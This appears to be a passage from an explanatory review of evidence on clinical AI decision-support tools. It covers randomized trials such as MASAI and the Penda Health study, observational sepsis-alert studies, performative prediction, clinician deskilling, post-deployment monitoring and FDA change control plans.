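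A before-and-after comparison has no group still waiting for the tool, so it can't separate the tool's effect from that of other changes in the same period. In 2019 and 2020, Penda added rule-based reminders to its medical records, and within a year clinicians' adherence to guidelines was above 90%, compared with a national baseline of 40%. But Penda was also running other quality programmes, so nobody can say how much the reminders contributed. Azamfirei and colleagues describe the same problem with sepsis alerts, because hospitals often change their procedures when they introduce one.

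### DECIDE-AI and CONSORT-AI

DECIDE-AI (2022), one of two reporting guidelines for systems used with real patients, covers small, early studies in live care, before a hospital commits to a large trial. Researchers following it describe the users and their training, how the system fitted into their work, how often they departed from its advice, and any changes to the system during the study. They also report malfunctions, errors and risks to patients. A study of 50 patients might show that nurses see an alert only after the doctor has left the ward, a problem that is better to find before a trial enrols 10,000.

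CONSORT-AI (2020) adds 14 items to CONSORT, the standard checklist for randomized trials. Researchers must state which version of the system they tested, how they obtained and selected its input data, and what happened when the data were poor or missing. They must also say what expertise users needed, how the output contributed to decisions, and how they analysed the system's errors. Without the version number, a hospital cannot tell whether the product on sale is the one in the trial. Like TRIPOD+AI, both guidelines cover reporting rather than design.

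### MASAI: mammography screening in Sweden

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, the software scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. This procedure resembles the deferral rules that CoDoC's developers had tested only in simulations, except that a radiologist still read every image.

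*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers that screening found. Data on interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last screening, took longer to collect. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published these data in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, and Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts.

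| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. It recalled 772 women who did not have cancer, compared with 765 in the control group, so the extra detections did not come from recalling many more healthy women.

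A count of detected cancers depends on the screening decision, because radiologists who recall more women will also find more tumours that would never have caused harm. Interval cancers are a better check, since they mostly come to light through symptoms or later tests, whatever the software displayed. Their rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so the trial narrowly ruled out an increase larger than that, but it did not show a decrease. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) nevertheless attributes a 12% reduction to AI-supported screening.

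Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening found, was statistically significantly higher with AI (338 of 420) than without (262 of 355), but this result also needs careful interpretation. Randomization should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet doctors diagnosed 65 more in the AI group. Chance may explain some of the difference, and the rest must be cancers that would otherwise have been found more than two years later or never. Screening found 76 more cancers with AI, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the additional cancers were probably not about to cause symptoms.

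Finding slow-growing cancers early can still save lives. Most of the additional invasive cancers were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The AI group also had fewer interval cancers that were invasive (75 against 89) or large (38 against 48), although the researchers report these differences only descriptively. But 23 of the additional screen-detected cancers were in situ, meaning they had not spread into the surrounding tissue, and some such cancers never do. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that none of the trial's three analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. The next screening round would help to distinguish earlier detection from overdiagnosis, because the control group should catch up if AI merely found cancers earlier.

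The trial tested the whole arrangement, so it does not show whether the benefit came from the marks on the images, the scores or the way second readings were allocated. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist who commented for Science Media Centre Spain, notes that it was also limited to one country, one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. The software has since changed. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares version 1.7, which was used in MASAI, with version 2.1. The newer version gave its top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but did not do so for more interval cancers (44.5% against 45.0%). It would therefore send more detectable cancers to two readers, but the cancers that screening misses would remain about as hard to find. Many Swedish regions have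 already begun to use AI in screening, according to Lund University.

### TREWS: a mortality difference without random assignment

The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University, monitors patients for sepsis and prompts a clinician to evaluate each alert. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes its use at five hospitals over two years. Among 469,419 encounters, TREWS raised 31,591 alerts and had a sensitivity of 82%. Clinicians evaluated 89% of the alerts, most of them within three hours, which is a far better response than hospitals usually get to sepsis alerts. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated.

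The mortality result comes from 6,877 patients with sepsis. Adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than when nobody did (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7%. All five hospitals used TREWS, and nobody randomized the alerts or the responses, so the study only compares patients whose clinicians responded quickly with those whose clinicians did not. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* nevertheless calls the study a trial and credits the system with reducing deaths.

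Clinicians may respond quickly for reasons that also affect survival. Suppose the alert has no effect. On quiet wards, staff confirm 80% of alerts in time and 12% of patients die. On busy wards, they confirm 40% in time and 18% of patients die because care is worse overall. With 1,000 patients on each kind of ward, 168 of the 1,200 patients with a timely confirmation die (14.0%), compared with 132 of the other 800 (16.5%). Comparing these two groups would wrongly suggest that the alert reduces mortality by 2.5 percentage points.

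The researchers adjusted for differences between patients, but only those in the records. A typical case of sepsis, for example, may be easier both to confirm and to treat, and the records may not show how typical it looked. *Transforming sepsis management* (Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues, 2025) adds that the study excluded false detections and patients who had received antibiotics before the alert. Excluding patients already on antibiotics is reasonable when testing whether the alert speeds up treatment, but excluding false detections means that the mortality figure cannot include any harm from unnecessary treatment. Hospitals could resolve most of these problems by running the system on every patient and displaying its alerts for a random half.

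Randomized evidence on sepsis alerts is scarce. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies in emergency care measured more than accuracy: one cluster-randomized trial in Thailand, one before-and-after comparison, and the TREWS study. In the Thai trial, 68% of sepsis patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour of arrival, compared with about 60% in the control group. This is good evidence that an alert can speed up treatment, but the difference between the groups had shrunk to 5.5 percentage points by the third hour, so some patients would have received antibiotics only slightly later without the alert.

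### Penda Health: fewer errors in the notes, no clear gain for patients

AI Consult runs in the background while a clinician fills in a patient's record. It shows a green mark if it finds no problem, a yellow mark that the clinician can choose to open, or a red alert that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training plus a supervised internship and often work without a senior colleague to consult.

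Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Physicians who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group, or about one diagnostic error avoided for every 18 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of the AI group's patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Several of the researchers worked for Penda or OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model the tool used. The reviewing physicians judged care from the notes, and the tool prompts clinicians to write fuller notes. A clinician who asked about a fever but did not write it down could be counted as having made an error.

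Three of the Penda researchers then worked with outside colleagues on a randomized trial at 16 Penda clinics, with treatment failure as the main outcome. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomized 103 clinical officers rather than patients to avoid contamination. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days, so the outcome did not depend on the original clinician's diagnosis.

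The trial found no statistically significant difference in its main outcome, treatment failure, which occurred in 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the control group. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds ratio was 0.77 in favour of AI (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08).

The raw figures slightly favour the control group and the adjusted ones favour AI. This can happen because the two groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. At Kawangware, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it, while at Pipeline 90 did and 585 did not. If treatment failed more often at the clinics where the AI group was large, the raw comparison would hide a benefit. The estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but each one is very uncertain because the clinics averaged only 12 failures. In addition, 61 patients in the AI group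 and 29 in the control group were lost to follow-up, which matters because each group had only about 100 failures.

Michigan Public (2026) reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure comes from the adjusted odds ratio, and Michigan Public did not mention that the AI group had more failures before adjustment. Agweyu and colleagues gave a plausible range of 13 fewer failures to one more per 1,000 patients, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that failures are so rare in primary care that a trial would need about 139,000 people.

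The trial did find that clinicians with the tool wrote better notes. In a review of 2,000 visits, their odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times those of clinicians without it, and the result for treatment plans was similar. But correct use of antibiotics, treatment of high blood pressure and referral of malnourished children did not differ significantly between the groups, and the AI group identified slightly fewer people at risk of diabetes. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the four cents the model cost, though the researchers chose this comparison after the trial.

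Clinicians often did not fully follow the advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of them, and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in about 4%. Clinicians followed it fully in only 20% of these cases and partly in 57%. The experts thought the clinician's decision whether to follow it was justified in just 28%. This suggests substantial underreliance, which would have weakened any effect on patients.

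Contamination may also have weakened the comparison between groups, despite the trial's design. Penda had offered its clinicians an earlier version of the tool since February 2024, so some control clinicians had probably already learned from it. A configuration error also gave some of them access during the trial, which the researchers recorded as 45 violations.

### A trial of risk scores for judges

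Outcomes are harder to interpret in court, because the judge's decision changes what the defendant can do. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Kosuke Imai, Zhichao Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied the Public Safety Assessment in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool uses a defendant's age and criminal history to score the risk of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime. They randomized whether the judge saw the scores in each case, and analyzed 1,891 first arrests.

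The scores had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on what defendants did afterwards. Weak evidence suggested that they led to more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high scores. Contamination is possible here as well, because the same court handled cases with and without reports. A judge who has seen many reports may start to weigh a criminal record in the same way even when no report is provided.

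Comparing rearrest rates alone would be misleading, because a judge can always reduce rearrests by jailing more people. Imai and colleagues therefore divided defendants into those who would offend whatever the judge decided, those whom a stricter decision would keep from offending, and those who would not offend either way. Nobody can observe which group a defendant belongs to. To estimate the effect on each group, the researchers had to assume that the records contained everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the defendant's conduct, which is the assumption that selective labels make doubtful.

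A later analysis of the trial, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (2024) by Eli Ben-Michael, James Greiner and colleagues, avoids that assumption for the main comparison. Here, a decision counts as wrong if the judge sets cash bail for someone who would have behaved well without it, or releases without bail someone who then offends. Suppose the judge decides 1,000 cases without the scores and 1,000 with them.

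| | Without scores | With scores |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail, did not offend | 560 | 570 |
| Released without bail, offended | 140 | 150 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 280 |

Let N be the number of people in each group who would behave well if released without bail. N is unknown, but randomization makes it about the same in both groups. Without the scores, the judge released 560 of these people without bail and wrongly set bail for the other N − 560. With the scores, the judge released 570 and wrongly set bail for N − 570, so the scores prevented ten such errors. They also led to ten more releases of people who offended, so the total number of errors did not change. This method can estimate the difference in errors between the groups, but not the number in either group, and it assumes that the scores affect defendants only through the judge's decision.

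Ben-Michael and colleagues found, using real data, that the tool's scores did not make the judge's bail decisions more accurate, and that replacing the judge with the tool's recommendations would have made them worse. But in the bail simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues, a formula did much better than judges. The two studies used different formulas, courts and definitions of error, so they do not contradict each other.

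### A field experiment in child protection

*Better Together?* describes an experiment that Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran at a US child-protection agency, where workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. The researchers randomized whether the workers could see an algorithm's risk score when making that decision.

The usual outcomes in child-protection data, such as a new investigation or a child's removal from home, are decisions by the agency itself. If the score made workers more suspicious of families, these outcomes would become more common even if children were no worse off. Grimon and Mills instead looked at hospital records of injuries, which exist whether or not the agency opens a case. They found that access to the score reduced hospital treatment for injuries by roughly 30% and narrowed racial differences in the agency's contact with families.

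Records of workers' discussions suggested that they achieved this because having the score let them concentrate on the details of the allegation. They did not simply follow the score. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment randomized only access to the score, not how workers used it. Serious injuries are uncommon and the experiment covered one agency, so the true effect could be considerably smaller. Hospital records also miss neglect and any injury for which nobody sought treatment.

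### Where trials have found benefits

Systems have done best when they point to something specific and the next step is obvious, as in mammography and colonoscopy. During a colonoscopy, the doctor can usually remove a growth as soon as it is found. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial with 685 patients in which software that marks possible growths during the examination raised the share of patients with a detected adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) from 40.4% to 54.8%. In another trial, with 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%. But the first trial's gains were mostly in growths smaller than a centimetre, and neither trial measured whether fewer people developed cancer.

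The contrast with Penda is partly due to what the researchers measured. AI succeeded in mammography and colonoscopy when judged by detection, and AI Consult succeeded when judged by its notes. On patient outcomes, MASAI showed only that interval cancers did not increase by more than the margin, and the Penda trial was inconclusive about a small benefit. About 98% of Penda's patients in each group had no treatment failure, so even perfect advice could have helped only a few of them.

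Explanations based on how the systems were designed are more speculative. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* suggests that TREWS did better than Epic's sepsis model largely because nurses and intensive-care doctors helped to design it, though it acknowledges that the two also differ in their training data, prediction targets and institutional support. Penda's clinicians also helped to design AI Consult, through many rounds of testing, but patients still did not clearly benefit. Involving users in the design may lead them to respond to more alerts, but it evidently does not guarantee better outcomes.

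The idea that a newer model would have changed the Penda result is also conjecture. GPT-4o was old by the time the trial appeared, and a better model might catch problems it missed. But experts considered most of GPT-4o's red alerts sound, and clinicians fully followed only one in five. The child-protection experiment hints that experts gain most when they have information the score lacks, but the judges in Dane County also had such information and did not improve. To test any of these explanations, researchers would have to randomize the feature in question, for example by giving half the clinicians a newer model or a different display of the same advice.

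## What changes after deployment

A trial tests one version of a system for a limited time. The randomized trial at Penda enrolled patients for about four months, but a clinic that adopts such a tool may use it for years. Over those years, the patients, the equipment and the software can change. Doctors also change the outcomes the system is supposed to predict when they act on its output, and relying on it may weaken their own skills.

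### Changes in the data

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on. Researchers distinguish three kinds, described in terms of the model's inputs, X, and the outcome, Y.

| Kind of shift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y given X) | A hospital opens a geriatric unit. Its patients are older, but the risk at any given age and set of test results is unchanged. |
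| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X given Y) | Flu becomes more common in winter, but people with flu have the same symptoms as before. |
| Concept shift | P(Y given X) | Possibly P(X) | A new drug halves the risk of death for patients with the same test results. |

Under covariate shift, a model whose probabilities are correct for every kind of patient remains correct. Few models are that accurate, and they tend to be least accurate for patients who were rare in the training data. Label shift makes the probabilities too high or too low overall, which the base-rate correction can fix. Concept shift is the hardest to deal with, because only new outcomes can show how the inputs now relate to outcomes.

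A change in record-keeping can cause concept shift even if the patients stay the same. Suppose doctors order a lactate test only when they suspect sepsis, and a model has learned to treat the order as a warning sign. If the hospital starts testing everyone on arrival, the model will overestimate the risk for most new patients. Imaging models can also degrade when a hospital changes its scanners, scanning protocols or image reconstruction method, according to *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention*.

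The size of the decline varies. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a diagnostic model for COVID-19 whose AUROC was about 0.70 over its first 19 weeks in use but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 between quarters of that period, so a hospital that checked only once could have got either figure. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports that a model for deaths after surgery had a modestly but significantly lower AUROC in live use than in the original study. The difference may not be a decline, because the original study included low-risk outpatients, whereas the live test covered inpatients.

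The supplier of a language model may replace the model behind a product without telling the hospitals that use it. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on the same questions about whether a number was prime. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the newer version followed the instruction to reason step by step less often. GPT-3.5 improved on the same task over the same period, so an update can help or harm. Either way, a hospital's earlier validation no longer applies to the model its doctors are using.

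### Changes in the outcomes

Suppose a system flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would deteriorate without treatment. Doctors treat all 100, and the treatment prevents 15 of the 30 deteriorations. The measured PPV falls from 30% to 15% because the alerts led to effective treatment.

Retraining on these data can undo the benefit. The new model learns that such patients have a 15% risk. If the alert threshold is 20%, it raises no alert for them, doctors don't treat them, and 30 in 100 deteriorate, as before. The next retraining restores the alerts, and the cycle repeats. Adding treatment to the model's inputs does not solve the problem if doctors treat every patient with an alert, because the data then contain no similar patients who went untreated.

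Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of such feedback. Let θ stand for a model's parameters, and D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results when people act on that model. The model's performative risk is its average loss on the data it brings about:

PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Here Z is a case's inputs and outcome, and ℓ is a measure of error, such as the squared difference between prediction and outcome. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if retraining on the data that result from its deployment gives the same model.

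Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β.

The sensitivity ε is the most the data distribution can move per unit change in the parameters. The constant γ is the least curvature of the loss, so a high value means the loss rises steeply away from its minimum. The constant β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the parameters or the data change. Each retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If that factor is 0.5, ten rounds reduce the distance about a thousandfold. If it is above 1, retraining may never converge. This guarantee does not cover the alert example, because a tiny change in a score near the threshold can change whether a patient gets treatment.

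A stable model can still leave people worse off. Adapting one of the paper's examples, suppose 70% of a group of borrowers would pay late at the ordinary interest rate. A bank charges more when the predicted risk is above 50%, and each percentage point above 50% causes another 0.1% of the group to pay late. A model that predicts 70% therefore makes the true rate 72%. Retraining raises the prediction to 72% and the true rate to 72.2%, and with further retraining both settle at about 72.2%. The stable model is calibrated, but more borrowers pay late than before the bank used it.

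The optimal model is even worse for these borrowers. It predicts a 75% risk, which makes the true rate 72.5%. Its average squared error is 0.2000, compared with 0.2006 for the stable model, because an outcome is easier to predict when it happens to more of the group. A bank that cared only about accuracy would therefore have a small incentive to overstate risk.

People may also change a model's inputs. In a simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, loan applicants altered details such as their number of open credit lines to look safer. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants could change little, and diverged when they could change a lot. *Endogenous conflict and the limits of predictive optimization* describes a similar problem in forecasting violent conflict, where rebels may move to avoid detection once a government acts on a forecast. Patients rarely try to fool a sepsis alert,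 so medicine is closer to the simpler case in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), in which a prediction changes the outcome but not the inputs. But a system that scores patients every 15 minutes will soon take in measurements that treatment has altered.

### Harmful predictions that come true

A prediction can also cause the outcome it predicts, so that the model looks accurate while doing harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of palliative radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to treat fewer patients because of the side effects, so it uses a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth and treats only patients with a good prognosis. Fast-growing tumours carry a worse prognosis but respond better to radiotherapy,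 so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients it helps most.

A hypothetical example shows the effect on the AUROC. Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind, and radiotherapy does not affect survival in patients with slow-growing tumours.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors with slow-growing tumours | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Survivors with fast-growing tumours | 40 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
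| AUROC of the model | 0.60 | 0.71 |

The model appears to have improved even though twenty more patients die within six months. In their own numerical experiments, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUROC by more than 0.1 without extreme treatment effects.

They also worked out when a change in AUROC indicates harm. Their result assumes that doctors previously treated everyone or no one, that the model divides patients into two groups and changes treatment for one of them, and that the mix of patients stays the same.

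| New policy | Earlier policy | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients with a good prognosis | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients with a good prognosis | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat high-risk patients | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat high-risk patients | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The last row resembles the results of a successful sepsis alert. Treatment brings the high-risk patients' outcomes closer to everyone else's, so the two groups become harder to tell apart and the AUROC falls. A hospital that withdrew the alert because of the lower AUROC would lose a system that was helping patients.

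A second theorem shows that if a model was calibrated on the old data and is still calibrated after doctors start using it, either it has not changed anyone's treatment or the treatment makes no difference to the patients whose care changed. Under these assumptions, perfect calibration before and after deployment is a sign that the model is useless for choosing treatments.

Real hospitals seldom meet these assumptions, because models use many inputs and doctors usually treated some patients and not others before the model arrived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend their table only for judging a model already deployed without proper testing. For a new model, they recommend randomly assigning which caregivers have access to it. They also suggest predicting each patient's outcome under a specified treatment, which separates a patient's risk from the care that similar patients happened to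 get. This requires either data from large randomized trials or records of everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

If a hospital withholds treatment from patients a model expects to die, the model's predictions can stay accurate even after the treatment has improved enough to save them. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical hospital that denies ECMO, a machine that does the work of the lungs, to patients with a predicted survival below 10%. Patients who have had a stem-cell transplant fall below that threshold and stop receiving ECMO. If ECMO later improves enough to save many of them, the hospital's records won't show it because these patients no longer receive it.

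### Changes in the experts' skills

Doctors who rely on a system may get worse at working without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* searched for direct evidence of this and found one study, by Budzyń and colleagues, of four endoscopy centres in Poland. The centres introduced AI that marks possible growths during a colonoscopy, but still performed some colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists were all experienced.

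The share of unassisted examinations that found an adenoma fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the drop reflects lost skill, about one patient in 17 had a missed adenoma that the same doctors would have found three months earlier. After adjustment for other factors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times the earlier odds.

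The study was an observational before-and-after comparison, so a change in the patients or the season could also explain the drop. Three months is very little time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may instead have paid less attention when the AI was off, which would be easier to reverse.

A later trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

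| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but did not clearly keep the gain. Their patients in the last phase were older and fewer had inflammatory bowel disease, and both differences make polyps more likely. After adjustment, these doctors' odds of finding a polyp in the last phase were 1.03 times their odds at the start (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12), so a loss as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely in this group, but a smaller loss is possible.

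Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unassisted work. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so a temporary effect could have worn off. The experienced Norwegians may also never have relied on AI much, because it did not help them find more polyps. Because the phases came in a fixed order, ordinary learning over the years could also have hidden a loss of skill, especially among the less experienced doctors.

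Two other studies are mildly reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues describe three years of observations by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after doctors began using it. Doctors who already found many adenomas continued to improve. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI got better results in later colonoscopies than those who had trained without it. But the study compared only six doctors, so differences in talent could easily explain the result.

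All this evidence comes from colonoscopy, where the AI helps with a visual search. Doctors who ask a language model for a diagnosis hand over more of the reasoning, and could lose either more or less skill than the doctors in these studies. A hospital can check for skill loss by having staff handle some cases without the system, but judging any one doctor this way is slow. If a doctor's detection rate is 28% over 100 unassisted colonoscopies, the true rate could be about nine percentage points higher or lower.

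### What a hospital can monitor

A hospital can detect some problems within hours by tracking how many patients have a missing blood result, whether the average age or score has changed, how many alerts the system raises, and how many of them staff override. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* reports that a widely used sepsis model raised more alerts early in the COVID-19 pandemic than before, which probably disrupted care. A daily count of alerts could reveal such a change long before anyone checked which patients had sepsis.

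*Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* notes that these counts are indirect, and they can miss a change that matters to patients. If a new strain of bacteria puts patients with the same vital signs in more danger, the inputs and the number of alerts may both stay the same. More overrides could mean the alerts have got worse or staff are tired of them. Sensitivity, PPV and calibration are more informative, but to calculate them the hospital has to wait for outcomes and apply a reference standard to each case.

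A control chart helps staff decide whether a change is more than chance. Suppose a system scores 200 patients a day and normally flags 10% of them. The expected number of alerts is 20, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 4.2. With the usual limits of three standard deviations either side, staff investigate if there are more than 32 alerts or fewer than eight. Chance alone would set off an investigation roughly once a year. (In practice, many of today's patients were also there yesterday, so it is better to base the limits on how much the count has varied in the past.)

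A control chart of the number of patients flagged each day reveals sudden changes much better than gradual ones. If the share of patients flagged rose from 10% to 12%, the daily count would take about a month on average to cross the limit. A cumulative chart, which adds up the daily differences from the expected count, usually detects a small but lasting change sooner. Accuracy is harder to chart because true cases are scarce. With 30 cases of sepsis a month and a normal sensitivity of 60%, the lower limit for monthly sensitivity is about 33%, so the system could miss half of all cases every month and rarely trigger an investigation.

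A language model needs an additional check because its vendor may update it without notice. The hospital can run a fixed set of cases with agreed answers through the model every week and compare the results. This can reveal an update without waiting for patient outcomes. A contract that fixes the model version and requires notice of changes would be better still.

### Withholding some alerts at random

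A chart of outcomes cannot distinguish a system that has stopped working from one whose alerts prevent the events it predicts. One solution is to hide a random share of the alerts from staff, who then care for those patients as they would without the system. In the example of 100 alerts, about 30% of patients with hidden alerts would deteriorate, compared with 15% of those with visible ones. The 30% shows that the model still identifies the right patients, and the difference of 15 percentage points shows that the alerts still help. Data from the patients with hidden alerts can also be used for retraining, because the alerts did not affect their care.

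The ethical objection is serious because if the alerts work as well as in this example, every 100 hidden alerts lead to 15 avoidable deteriorations. Doctors can still find the problem without an alert, but this does little to protect patients if they usually don't. Hiding alerts is easiest to justify when nobody knows whether they help, which is common because few systems have been tested in a randomized trial. It becomes harder to justify as evidence of benefit builds up. An ethics committee should therefore agree in advance on how many alerts to hide, which ones to exempt (such as those with very high scores), and what result would end the practice.

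Hospitals can estimate an alert's effect without hiding any alerts by comparing patients who score just above the alert threshold with those who score just below it. If the threshold is 25, patients who score 24 and 26 are probably much alike, but only those who score 26 get an alert. A difference in their outcomes suggests that the alert has an effect. This comparison requires many patients with scores near the threshold, and it does not show whether alerts help patients with much higher scores.

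### When to switch a system off

A hospital should decide before launch what would make it switch a system off or return to an earlier version. *Digital infrastructures and data interoperability in radiology for prevention* recommends such "stop rules" and a named owner. For a sepsis alert, the hospital might switch it off at once if a laboratory feed fails, and review it within a week if the number of alerts crosses the control limit. A fall in AUROC or PPV should lead to an investigation rather than automatic withdrawal, since clinicians who act on the alerts may be preventing the outcomes the system predicts.

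A hospital cannot always go back to an earlier version of the system or to working without it. It needs a working copy of the earlier version, which the supplier of an online language model may no longer offer. To work without the system, it needs staff who can still do the job unaided, and enough of them. If it has cut the number of radiologists because the system reduces the readings they must do, switching the system off will leave too few people to read the scans.

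### Updates under FDA change control plans

A manufacturer normally has to go back to the regulator to make a significant change to a regulated device. A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer get certain changes approved in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and introducing them, and their likely impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new submission for each one.

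The 2024 version of the FDA's guidance on planned changes to machine-learning devices divides the methods for making those changes into data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures. For example, the maker of a sepsis device might plan to retrain it every year on records from at least five hospitals, test it on patients from two others, and release the new version only if sensitivity had fallen by no more than two percentage points. Adding a prediction of kidney failure would be outside that plan. The guidance is not binding, so a manufacturer may propose another approach that complies with the law.

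Such a plan makes updates more predictable, but its value depends on its tests. Van Amsterdam and colleagues criticise the FDA's earlier principles for such plans because the proposed monitoring seems to focus on predictive performance. The sepsis device in the example could pass its yearly test on data that its own alerts had altered. The plans also do not cover software outside the FDA's rules.

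### How many hospitals monitor their models

Much of the monitoring falls to hospitals, and many do not do it. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that in 2024, 58.1% of US hospitals using machine learning in their records systems evaluated and monitored models after introducing them. The share that checked the accuracy of most or all of their models rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024, and the share that checked for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%.

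These figures probably overstate how closely hospitals watch their models. They are self-reported, and *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* says the national survey asks what proportion of a hospital's predictive models has been through each kind of evaluation. A hospital that checked its models once after launch could give the same answer as one that checks them every day. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* states that most of the hospitals that did monitor their models had no continuous way of detecting drift.

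## What human oversight requires

Human oversight means the arrangements that let people detect, correct or stop a system's errors. It includes monitoring a model's alerts and accuracy, and checking individual cases. Each kind catches different errors, but policies often call for human oversight without specifying which kind.

### Forms of oversight and the errors they catch

Gaube and colleagues work through the example of software that checks head CT scans for bleeding. It marks suspicious areas, gives a probability of a bleed, and moves suspected cases up the radiologist's worklist.

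The radiologist reads every scan and signs every report, so no diagnosis takes effect without her approval. She can catch an error that is visible in a single scan, such as a harmless calcium deposit marked as a bleed. A pattern across scans is much harder for her to notice. Suppose the software finds 90% of the bleeds on images from the hospital's old scanner but only 80% on images from a new one. If she reads ten scans with bleeds from the new scanner each month, the software will miss about two of them instead of one, and she will probably attribute the extra miss to chance.

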